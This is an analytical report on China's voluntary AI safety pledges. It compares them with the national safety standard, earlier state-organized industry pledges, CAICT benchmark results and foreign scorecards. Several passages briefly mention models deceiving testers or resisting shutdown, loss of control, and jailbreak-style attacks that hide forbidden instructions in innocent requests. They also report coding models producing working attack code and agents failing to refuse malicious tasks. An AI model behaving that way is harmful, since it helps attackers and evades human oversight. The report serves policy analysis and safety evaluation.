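Chinese developers have to pass one kind of *anquan* test whether or not they signed a pledge. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it is used in the filing that public chatbots need.

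At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to overthrow the socialist system and including harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

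The standard recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the others. The smallest acceptable bank could thus have 400 questions on socialist values, a fifth of the total, and only 40 on accuracy and reliability. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it can't pass by training the model to avoid politics altogether.

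The list of 31 risks doesn't include models deceiving their testers or resisting shutdown. It doesn't explicitly include help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons either, though the item on other illegal content could cover it.

Ten of the first seventeen signatories helped draft this standard: Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, DeepSeek, 360, China Mobile, 01.AI and MiniMax. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media and political language, infers that the standard probably reflects what the pledge means by safety. He describes this as "a Party-led initiative that puts political security first".

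Colville supports this with sample test questions that a body important in drafting the standard helped write. The questions classed advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity". He then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave stock praise for government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's named some but also praised the government's work. Colville used DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so its answer suggests that the bias was in the model itself and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

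One question to each of three models is a small test, but the results fit the House committee's findings about DeepSeek. Colville's inference about the pledge is less well supported. CAICT, which wrote the pledge, is not among the organizations that drafted the standard. The pledge doesn't mention socialist values, and it singles out practical fields for testing, such as healthcare and finance. The standard also includes plenty of ordinary safety engineering, such as requirements that developers look for hidden backdoors, check their open-source components for vulnerabilities and tell users about a service's limits.

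Colville's case is stronger as a prediction about how companies will behave. A developer with one red team and a launch deadline will probably prioritize the tests required for its filing. Beijing's backing may then do a lot to make models avoid forbidden subjects but little to make them refuse to help a hacker.

### Is the official idea of safety widening?

Alvin Wang Graylin heard similar accounts in Shanghai in July 2026. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, with relatively little attention to misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, Graylin and colleagues report. Companies mostly treated safety as complying with government rules, and loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. Graylin doesn't name these contacts, but people who deal with the rules every day should know what officials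 ask for.

Paul Triolo, another contributor to the collection, left the same conference more hopeful. He writes that *anquan* has usually meant public safety and social stability, but this is beginning to change. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

Official documents give Triolo some support. In September 2024 a framework released under the guidance of the CAC, the regulator best known for censorship, acknowledged that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added the principle of "preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reported that in May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on agents that require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. CAICT and its partners also added language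 on misuse in high-risk settings to the July 2025 Commitments Framework.

CAICT's plans for safety testing have expanded more than the testing itself. On 10 February 2026 it released a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, with a new "frontier" part on deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The results it published during 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, according to AI Safety in China. In July Chinese authorities began building another safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

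Graylin and Triolo may both be right, because new ideas can appear in frameworks and speeches well before officials start asking companies about them. The most useful sign for foreigners would be a change to the mandatory tests. If developers had to show, before filing a model, that it would not help with a cyberattack, Beijing would be using its strongest power to enforce something that foreign customers also want. So far CAICT has gone furthest in writing such tests, but it can't stop a launch.

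At least one signatory, DeepSeek, has its own policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and published a summary of it on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company will withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and that an internal ethics committee must approve the open release of its more capable models. This policy is much closer to the Seoul text, which DeepSeek hasn't signed, than to the pledge it signed. The committee may exist more because of the binding ethics measures of April 2026 than because of either pledge.

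## What became of earlier state-organized industry pledges in China

Chinese state bodies have organized voluntary industry pledges since at least 2002, so some are old enough to judge. The closest precedent for the AI Safety Commitments is the AIIA's own draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline. The alliance published the draft on 31 May 2019, with 18 articles on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. Singer relies on this precedent and treats the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 as the foundation of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

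### The AIIA's two pledges of 2019

The alliance worked on two pledges around that time. One, the general Joint Pledge, was open for comment until 30 June 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019), which includes the full draft in English, noted that it was unclear whether all AIIA members would sign a final version. No final text or list of signatories appears to be public, so outsiders can't check whether anyone kept the pledge.

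The second pledge was narrower and applied to companies that use recommendation algorithms. Sheehan (2024) reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that in early 2019 the CAC told the AIIA to set up a committee on AI's role in online content. CAICT led the committee, which drafted the pledge. Companies would promise to protect users' data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture".

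The table compares the main requirements of the later rules, as Sheehan lists them, with the closest promise in either text. Article numbers refer to the general Joint Pledge. The algorithm rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and the deepfake rules on 10 January 2023.

| Rules | Requirement | Nearest promise in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | Spread "positive energy" and let staff adjust lists of top searches | Committee's pledge: "positive and healthy" culture |
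| Algorithms | Let users turn off recommendations and delete the tags that personalize them | Committee's pledge: users' right to choose |
| Algorithms | Explain an algorithm that has a major impact on a user's rights | Article 6: explainable and traceable decisions |
| Algorithms | No "unreasonable" price discrimination | Article 9: no discrimination by race, gender, age or religion |
| Algorithms | No monopolistic practices | Article 12: try to break up platform monopolies |
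| Algorithms | Fair pay and rest for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets | None (Article 13 covers retraining for people whose jobs AI replaces) |
| Algorithms | Register influential algorithms and assess their security | Article 5: evaluate security, but no register |
| Deepfakes | Watermark generated content | None |
| Deepfakes | Remind users to get a person's consent before editing their face or other biometric features | Article 7: privacy in general |
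| Deepfakes | No "fake news"; review prompts and outputs | None |

The general pledge and the rules share broad principles that appear in many statements on AI ethics. The committee's pledge matches the rules more closely, particularly on user choice and "positive" content. But the CAC had commissioned that pledge, and its binding rules of December 2019 already required platforms to "actively present" positive information and respect users' selections. The resemblance may simply mean that the committee wrote down what the CAC wanted.

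Under Article 5 of the 2019 general pledge, companies would ensure that people could supervise an AI system and quickly take it over, to avoid "loss of system control". This promise has no real counterpart in the rules. The algorithm rules do call for human intervention, but in lists of trending topics, to keep them in line with "mainstream value orientations". So the part of the pledge closest to foreign safety researchers' concerns did not become law.

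### Would the rules have come anyway?

State organization probably makes Chinese AI companies' safety pledges more credible abroad. The CAC alone issued the drafts of both sets of rules. The industry ministry and the police ministry co-signed the final versions, and the market regulator, which enforces competition law, also signed the final algorithm rules.

The party was interested in recommendation algorithms before either pledge. By 2016, ByteDance's Toutiao, which used an algorithm to choose what people read, had become the most popular news app in China. In September 2017 the People's Daily attacked such algorithms on its website three days in a row. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Deepfakes became an issue in February 2019, when a video with one actress's face swapped for another's went viral. Two months later, legislators proposed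 a change to the civil code to address deepfakes. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put both technologies on its list of subjects for regulation.

Sheehan also traces several provisions to sources outside the alliance. The protection for workers followed a magazine exposé in September 2020 about food-delivery riders who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. The clause on monopolies most likely came from the market regulator. The official term for deepfakes, "deep synthesis", came from a report by Tencent's research institute, which wanted a less alarming word.

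"Foundation" therefore overstates the AIIA's contribution. Sheehan claims only that the committee let the CAC learn about the technologies and try out possible rules, and that it gave outsiders a preview of those rules. The committee also turned its draft requirements for news recommendations into a certificate that companies could obtain by 2020, well before the rules took effect.

A weaker version of Singer's argument still holds. The alliance's work did come before regulation, and someone who followed it in 2019 would have had useful early warning. But the CAC's request for that work was a better sign that regulation was coming, and the CAC had no visible part in the December 2024 pledge.

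In September 2023 the AIIA founded a committee on AI safety and security, whose tasks include supporting policy development. Its head, Shi Lin of CAICT, had also led the 2019 committee.

The timing is not yet strong evidence either way. The CAC's draft rules on algorithms came about 27 months after the draft Joint Pledge. At the same pace, a draft rule based on the AI Safety Commitments would appear around March 2027. However, the CAC issued its first, cruder rules on deepfakes and recommendations before the end of 2019, within a year of giving the alliance its task.

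### The internet companies' pledge of 2002

The Internet Society of China, which organized the July 2026 pact on AI agents and personal data, launched a much broader pledge on 16 March 2002. *China Internet Portals Sign Pact*, an Associated Press story published in Government Technology, reported that more than 300 organizations had signed. The state was fairly openly involved. Tencent (2002) announced that it had signed in June at an event that Guangdong's communications administration and the provincial internet society organized.

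The Internet Society of China's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002) included ordinary promises about fair competition, hacking and users' privacy. It also committed websites to remove information that might "jeopardize state security and disrupt social stability". Internet access providers promised to inspect foreign and domestic sites and block those that spread harmful information.

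On paper, this pledge had more enforcement than the AI Safety Commitments. Any signatory could report another to the society, which could investigate, tell the other members what it found and expel the offender. Signatories could also complain about the society to the government department above it. But the society shared its findings only with members, and the heaviest penalty was expulsion from a group that companies had joined voluntarily.

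The state didn't rely on the pledge. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002) reported on binding censorship rules and the pledge as related developments. In December 2003, Sina, Sohu, Netease and dozens of other news sites signed another pledge, promising to "voluntarily submit to government administration and public supervision", according to the CECC, a US congressional commission on China.

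It is hard to say how much the 2002 pledge changed what companies did. Signatories promised to obey regulations that already applied to them, so a website that deleted a forbidden article may have been keeping its promise, following the law or protecting its licence. In the earlier formula, *b*, the chance that a company does what it pledged anyway, was already high.

Foreigners did react to this pledge, because Yahoo's China office had signed it. Human Rights Watch (2002) feared that Yahoo would keep its promises and warned that doing so would make it "become an agent of Chinese law enforcement". The same fear is behind the third reading, and here it came from the content of the pledge. The six AI commitments do not include reporting users or blocking information, so the 2002 case is a poor guide to how much harm the AI pledge could do.

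### The carmakers' pledge on prices

In 2023 Chinese carmakers were in a price war that began when several of them followed Tesla's price cuts. On 6 July the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers (CAAM), the industry's main association, gathered 16 companies, including BYD, Nio, SAIC and Tesla, at a forum in Shanghai to sign a letter with four commitments. One was to avoid disrupting fair competition with "abnormal" prices. DIGITIMES (2023) reports that the pledge was non-binding and that the industry ministry had directed the association to organize it.

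The next day, Tesla launched a programme that gave extra incentives to buyers referred by existing customers, according to a Reuters story published in The Financial Express as *China's auto group retracts pledge to avoid 'abnormal pricing'* (2023). The programme was global, and whether it broke the pledge depends on what "abnormal pricing" means.

A day later, the association deleted the clause on prices. According to Yicai Global, it said the clause breached China's anti-monopoly law, presumably because competitors may not agree on how to price their products. *Chinese Automobile Association Takes back its Floor Price Setting Words* (Zou, 2023) reports that the association told the 16 companies to set prices independently. The other three commitments, including a promise not to use deceptive marketing, stayed in the letter.

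The price war continued. Gasgoo's *Automakers Shorten Payment Terms, But Why Are Suppliers Still Complaining?*, written after February 2026, describes three years of "brutal" price competition and falling profit margins.

This pledge is the clearest failure of the four, and it involved the ministry that supervises CAICT. The ministry's backing did not ensure that anyone had checked whether the main promise complied with existing law. The failure is weaker evidence that the ministry was insincere, because it had good reason to want the price war to end. The AI Safety Commitments are unlikely to fail in the same way, since a promise to test models doesn't fix prices.

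### The promise to pay suppliers within 60 days

Two years later the ministry tried again with a different promise. Squeezed by the price war, carmakers had been paying their suppliers later and later. According to China Daily, a revised State Council regulation that took effect on 1 June 2025 requires large companies to pay small and medium-sized suppliers within 60 days of delivery, unless industry norms justify other terms. That month, 17 carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days. Caixin's *China Carmakers Speed Supplier Payments Under ‘Anti-Involution’ Push* (2026) says they did so "under regulatory guidance". The ministry publicly backed the commitment on 12 June (China Daily, *Chinese ministry backs carmakers' payment commitment to suppliers*, 2025).

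At first the results looked good. In February 2026 CAAM announced that the 17 companies took an average of 54 days to pay, about 10 fewer than a year before. Most, but not all, had met the target, according to Gasgoo's *CAAM Releases Survey Report*.

In a July 2026 survey by an industry body, however, several parts makers said that some carmakers delayed inspections, invoices or approvals, so the 60 days started late. Gasgoo's *Chinese Automotive Payment Period Governance Enters "Annual Exam"* (2026) reports that the whole payment cycle could last around 180 days. Some suppliers waited 250 to 300 days for cash because carmakers paid them with drafts, which are promises to pay at a later date. If a contract has a 70-day term and the carmaker then pays with a six-month draft, the supplier gets cash after about 250 days. With a 120-day term, the wait is about 300 days.

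Company accounts also look worse than the association's survey. *China Pushes Automakers to Pay SME Suppliers Within 60 Days* (Huang, 2026) reports that the average turnover period for accounts payable at 14 listed carmakers was about 187 days in the first half of 2026, 23 days longer than at the end of 2025. This measures how large a company's unpaid bills are relative to its business, so it isn't directly comparable with the 54 days. Some of the increase may be seasonal, but the figure probably would not have risen if carmakers had begun paying much faster.

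On 7 September 2026, the ministry and the market regulator responded with a notice that made the promise more precise, to close the loopholes. Carmakers must inspect ordinary parts within three working days. If they don't respond by then, the parts count as accepted and the payment period starts. They may not force suppliers to take drafts instead of cash. The two regulators will summon companies that deliberately stretch their payment terms and order them to correct this, according to Gasgoo's *Automaker Supplier Payment Terms Tightened Further* (2026). Yicai Global's *CAAM to Scrutinize Supplier Payment Practices at Major Chinese Carmakers* (2026) describes this as turning a voluntary initiative into "a formal regulatory requirement".

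On 16 November CAAM announced how it would check compliance. The 17 companies must report on their 2026 payments by 31 January 2027. The association will pick at least 15 suppliers of each company at random, and its teams can examine contracts, invoices and payment records and visit sites. It will report the results to the ministry and then publish them.

This is the best precedent for the view that state organization makes pledges more credible. The industry ministry backed a voluntary promise, found after a year that companies were getting around it, and wrote detailed rules with an inspection scheme. CAICT has proposed a similar move from disclosure to verification for the AI pledge. The ministry has also used this method with battery makers, 11 of which responded to a similar 60-day initiative, according to AutoTechInsight's *CATL, CALB and Sunwoda pledge 60-day supplier payments*.

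Caution is warranted because the first inspection results are not out yet and CAAM is checking an industry it represents, much as CAICT would be if it tested AIIA members. CAAM's earlier figure of 54 days also missed most of what suppliers were complaining about. A summons is a mild penalty, though Caixin's *China Tightens Rules to Speed Automakers’ Payments to Suppliers* (2026) says regulators warned of heavier ones.

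### When did a pledge become binding?

The payment pledge had several advantages over the others, and most of them are missing from the AI Safety Commitments.

| Pledge | Did binding rules already support it? | Could outsiders measure it? | Who in China would complain about a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet, 2002 | Yes | Partly | The authorities |
| AIIA drafts, 2019 | Partly | Mostly not | Users and the CAC |
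| Car prices, 2023 | No, the law forbade the main promise | Not without a definition of "abnormal" | Rival carmakers |
| Supplier payments, 2025 | Yes, for smaller suppliers | Yes, in days | Suppliers |
| AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Partly | Mostly not | Users, if they found out |

Where binding rules followed or accompanied a pledge, the state already wanted the result for its own reasons. It wanted to control online content in 2002 and 2019, and to protect small suppliers in 2025. The pledge was one of several tools, and usually not the first. So a pledge can be a reasonable sign of where policy is heading even if it doesn't cause the policy. A foreign observer would have learned more from the punishment of Toutiao in 2019 and the State Council's regulation in 2025 than from the pledges companies signed.

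This suggests that some promises in the AI Safety Commitments will be kept better than others. Data protection and content control already have strong backing in Chinese law, and regulators would probably pursue them without any pledge. Red-teaming for dangerous capabilities is more like what the pledge to pay suppliers would have been without a State Council regulation behind it or suppliers pressing for payment.

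A pledge's precision also seems to matter. The ministry could see that carmakers were evading a 60-day limit because people could count the days, but the AI pledge contains nothing comparable to count.

Political timing is another possible explanation. Sheehan writes that the CAC left much to self-regulation from 2015 to 2019 and then became far more hands-on from 2020 to 2022. The AIIA's drafts came just before that change. The same texts might have looked more or less important had they come two years later or earlier.

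Four cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. If we count only the payment pledge as one that the state turned into a requirement, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate lies between about 8 and 66 percent. If we also count the 2019 drafts, the range is about 19 to 81 percent. Both ranges assume that every rate was equally likely beforehand and that the four cases are a random sample. But the sample isn't random. These pledges are easy to find because something happened to them, while forgotten pledges leave little record, so the true rate is probably lower than the cases suggest.

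These four cases also don't let us estimate the chance that Beijing would organize a pledge it didn't mean to enforce, which the earlier calculation depended on. We would need to know what officials intended in each case, and we can't infer that from the outcome alone, since the 2023 pledge failed even though officials wanted it to work. Accounts of the four cases also don't mention the state punishing any company for breaking the pledge itself.

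None of the four pledges was made chiefly to foreigners. Yahoo and Tesla signed because they did business in China. The 2002 text included a clause on following the international rules that China had accepted, and the 2019 draft encouraged work on international standards, but these were minor parts of documents written for Chinese industry. The four cases therefore provide very little evidence about the diplomatic reading. They do suggest one disadvantage for foreign customers. Chinese parts makers still waiting for payment could complain to a ministry that wanted to keep them in business, but a hospital in Brazil that suspects a Chinese developer of skipping its safety tests has nowhere comparable to complain.

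## What signatories have done since 2024

Two years after the first companies signed, foreign customers have a fair amount of evidence to look at, including what the signatories have published and how their models do in tests. Most of this evidence comes from CAICT, which rarely names a company whose model did badly.

### What eighteen companies disclosed

CAICT and the AIIA put the July 2025 disclosures on a public website. Four of the 22 companies that had signed by then published nothing there, and CAICT's report doesn't name them. Some may have joined too late to take part, since five of the 22 were new signatories.

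The site gives short summaries of 43 practices, which Concordia AI called "relatively generic" and not detailed enough to show what individual companies do. Concordia AI describes them as common practices, so several companies may share one. If none were shared, the average would be about 2.4 practices per company for six promises.

CAICT's January 2026 report is more specific about a few signatories, though it doesn't link these examples to the disclosures:

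- China Mobile issued internal guidance on the risks of running AI infrastructure, providing AI services and using them.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and stages break-ins to find flaws, such as ways for outsiders to reach its models without permission.
- Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for known weaknesses.
- Ant Group worked with two universities on a method for finding contaminated Chinese text in a model's training data.

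These are real safety measures that fit the promises on risk management, data and infrastructure, but they are mostly ordinary security work. For the risks that most worry foreign safety researchers, CAICT uses examples from abroad. It takes OpenAI's framework as its model for deciding how much frontier risk to accept, and its examples of testing for deception come from Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British safety organization. If a signatory had published something comparable by then, CAICT would have had strong reason to feature it.

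The Chinese signatories have disclosed some of how they meet their commitments, but nobody appears to check the disclosures, and CAICT still treats that as future work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* studied American companies' pledges and recommended that companies proactively disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

More detail would help most on red-teaming. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, summarizes an interview in which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. They depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. The pledge could therefore go beyond what the law requires on red-teaming.

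### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's tests are better evidence than the disclosures because the companies don't write the results. CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 through the AIIA, with more than 30 other organizations. The benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, such as hiding a forbidden instruction inside an innocent request. CAICT counts how often a model gives a harmful answer or refuses to give one.

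To test models that write software, CAICT turned pieces of real open-source code into risky tasks, then used attack methods to produce more than 15,000 malicious requests in nine programming languages. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. All three companies had signed the pledge seven months earlier. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

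The full results followed in November, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes them. People without expertise who asked for code in ordinary language got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. Without any changes, 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced attack methods, and they resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious use.

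These are poor results, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing them. But they don't show that anyone broke the pledge, because the pledge doesn't require a company to hold back a model that does badly. Some of the 15 models may also be older than the pledge. CAICT rated only Chinese models, so a customer can't use the ratings to judge whether an American one would have done better.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, found that CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models. For example, one unnamed "domestic reasoning large model" from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it. In one exception, CAICT and Ant Group named DeepSeek's R1 when they reported that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

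Eleven of the 15 coding models had medium or high risk. Only six of the 15 came from Zhipu and DeepSeek, so at least five of the eleven must be Alibaba's. The totals don't show whether either of the other two companies on its own had any medium- or high-risk models, since all of DeepSeek's or all of Zhipu's could be among the four safest.

CAICT knows which models did badly and can tell the ministry or press the developer in private. In the earlier formula for punishment, this raises *d*, the chance that a failure comes to light, at least within the Chinese state. Because the published results are anonymous, a customer in Brazil learns only that some Chinese coding models are risky. Anonymity probably also makes companies more willing to take part, and CAICT relies on their cooperation.

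A developer's cooperation matters less for open models, which anyone can download and test without permission. *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open models. Foreign buyers could pay for their own tests of those models and publish the results with the developers' names.

### The tests of 2026

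In 2025, Ding compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only CAICT's received regular updates. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he still thought the benchmark's scope was shrinking, because the updates he had seen covered only hallucinations. He later corrected this after finding the coding results. In the hallucination test, all 15 models made things up more than 10 percent of the time.

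In March 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests, which it planned to run in June and July before issuing certificates and publishing results. The subjects included coding models, AI smartphones, platforms for developing large models, and the use of agents to automate security tests. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect to fail can stay away. A customer could learn something about a company from its certificate, but a company without one might have a bad model or might not have applied.

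CAICT's first results of the year covered agents that run on a user's own device. AI Safety in China reports that the agents seldom produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. Failing to refuse is arguably worse for an agent than producing harmful content, since an agent can act on a bad instruction as well as answer it.

CAICT has planned a wider range of tests but doesn't consider every risk urgent. In a November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, and gave loss of control over very advanced AI a "medium-low" priority. It considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and asked for long-term monitoring. CAICT also said in the report that Chinese evaluations concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

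The benchmark that Chinese authorities began building in July 2026 seems to continue in this direction. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another institute under the industry ministry, is recruiting companies and experts to help build it. Chen reports that it will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. The standard used in the mandatory filing for chatbots also has 31 risks in five categories, so the benchmark is probably meant to test for the same ones. The centre describes the benchmark as support for industrial compliance.

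If that guess is right, the ministry is putting new effort into testing what the law already requires. That would help customers who worry about privacy or discrimination, but it would do little to show whether companies keep promises that go beyond the law. The centre also said that existing frameworks don't meet the needs of safety governance, which is odd because CAICT, under the same ministry, had released a new version of its benchmark five months earlier.

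### How outsiders grade the companies

The best-known foreign scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table leaves out France's Mistral, which came last. Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
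| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F | D- |

The column on risk assessment is the closest to the promise to test models, and all three Chinese companies failed it. But the index's criteria go beyond the pledge and include tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and outside review. The experts also worked mainly from public information and a survey, so companies scored lower if they did not disclose what they do, as with the White House scores. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios'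 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The Chinese companies did better on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba both beat Meta. This category includes standard safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarks on AI-generated content, which are closer to what Chinese regulators ask for. According to the index, the three companies' ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership".

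Zhipu's and DeepSeek's grades have fallen since the winter, but the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The two editions are therefore not fully comparable, which makes the lower grades weaker evidence that the companies' efforts have declined.

The index's five indicators for voluntary commitments cover the Seoul Commitments, a G7 reporting scheme, an EU code of practice, a statement on superintelligence and the institute's own survey. None covers the AI Safety Commitments, so DeepSeek and Alibaba get no credit for signing them, at least under that heading, on a scorecard that foreigners are likely to read.

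Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform evaluates models rather than company documents. In early 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after a redesign, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Either more capable models or weaker safeguards can raise the indices, so the increase doesn't show whether signatories kept their pledges.

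### Who has published a safety framework?

When the institute stopped collecting evidence, none of the three Chinese companies in its index had published the kind of safety framework the Seoul Commitments require.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published China's first comprehensive framework. The laboratory is a state-backed institute that belongs to CnAISDA but didn't sign the companies' pledge. The framework sets red lines and earlier warning signs for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The two organizations also tested 18 large models against it. The framework shows that a Chinese institution can publish specific thresholds without getting into trouble, which makes the companies' silence harder to blame on the state.

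DeepSeek has since broken that silence with the policy summary it published on 3 December 2026, but it is too early to know whether the company follows it. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter that autumn, Zhipu staged the release of GLM-5.3, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot worked to curb the use of its Kimi model in cyberattacks. Zhipu and ByteDance are signatories. Moonshot was not among the 22, so its example suggests that competition, regulation or worry about hacking can lead a Chinese developer to act without the pledge.

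All five American companies in a table the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025 had signed the Seoul Commitments and published frameworks. The table listed Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented theirs, OpenAI as still in progress, and the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as unclear. The judgement on xAI rested on the company's own survey answer. By the following summer, the institute was reporting that nothing at xAI linked a breached threshold to a release decision, so American companies' self-reports need checking too.

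Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that global compliance with the Seoul Commitments was patchy and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Zhipu, a signatory, still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. It scored 0.88 in the index, on a scale where a C is 2.0, while Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul text, scored 0.87. A comparison of two companies is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the stricter pledge changed what Zhipu did.

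So the wording of the Seoul Commitments can't fully explain why the American companies published more. They also face legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and the institute notes that several added detail to their frameworks as those deadlines approached.

The American record has worsened in one respect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Outsiders could notice this change because the promises were in writing, whereas a Chinese signatory could become just as reckless without breaking its pledge.

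### Was DeepSeek missing from the second round?

Elmgren and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek and some other key companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the Commitments Framework of July 2025. It would be a bad sign for the pledge if DeepSeek had refused to renew it. Others reply that the Framework was only a plan for later work, which companies hadn't yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first pledge.

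The documents mostly support the second account. Research institutions launched the Framework, and neither its text nor CAICT's announcement lists any companies, so DeepSeek was not left off a published list. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the number of signatories for the December 2024 pledge but not for the Framework.

CAICT's new website listed five additional signatories when the Framework came out, and Concordia AI reported both under the same heading, so the two could easily be confused. DeepSeek was not one of the five because it had signed with the original 17. The two groups make up the 22 signatories that CAICT still counted in January, which suggests that DeepSeek had not left.

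Calling the Framework a "work plan" isn't quite right either, because it contains seven promises and is meant to serve as its authors' code of conduct. CAICT plans to carry it out with the "signing companies" (签署企业), which seems to assume that their earlier signatures also cover the Framework. It is still unclear whether DeepSeek considers itself bound by the seventh promise and the new language on misuse. Elmgren and colleagues may also have known of invitations that were never made public. On the public evidence, though, DeepSeek's supposed absence shouldn't count against it.

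### No known penalty

There is no public record of CAICT, the AIIA or the industry ministry penalizing, warning or expelling a signatory for breaking the AI Safety Commitments. CAICT's January 2026 report mentions no complaint against a company and no procedure for handling complaints.

Officials apparently didn't use the two best opportunities to rebuke signatories in public, though they may have warned companies in private. Four signatories didn't join the July 2025 disclosures, and CAICT reported the participation of the other 18 as a success. CAICT also gave two coding models from signatories its high-risk rating, but released the scores without announcing any consequence for the developers.

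Neither case was a clear breach. The fifth commitment requires companies to disclose their safety measures, but not on CAICT's website, and the second sets no passing grade. The lack of penalties therefore reflects less badly on Beijing, because officials would struggle to show that a signatory had broken commitments this vague. That doesn't reassure foreign customers, who would have the same difficulty.

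## Which reading American analysts have adopted

Singer wrote or co-wrote all three American works in the table below that discuss the AI Safety Commitments. The first, from January 2025, comes closest to the favourable reading. By October 2025, Singer and two co-authors were waiting to see whether the companies would comply. Neither article argues that foreigners should trust the pledges more because a state institute organized them.

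The other works either predate the pledge or cover a related subject, such as CAICT's tests or Beijing's AI diplomacy. Two are from July 2026. One is DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's Shanghai speech. The other is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. An author's opinion of Chinese diplomacy may hint at what they would think of the pledges, but the last column gives only stated views.

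| Author | Date | Does the work discuss the pledges? | The state's role, according to the author | Reading of the pledges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luong and Arnold (CSET) | 2021 | No, too early | The AIIA's work reflects central government priorities | None stated |
| Sheehan (Carnegie) | 2024 | No, too early | The CAC used an AIIA committee to learn about algorithms and try out rules | None stated |
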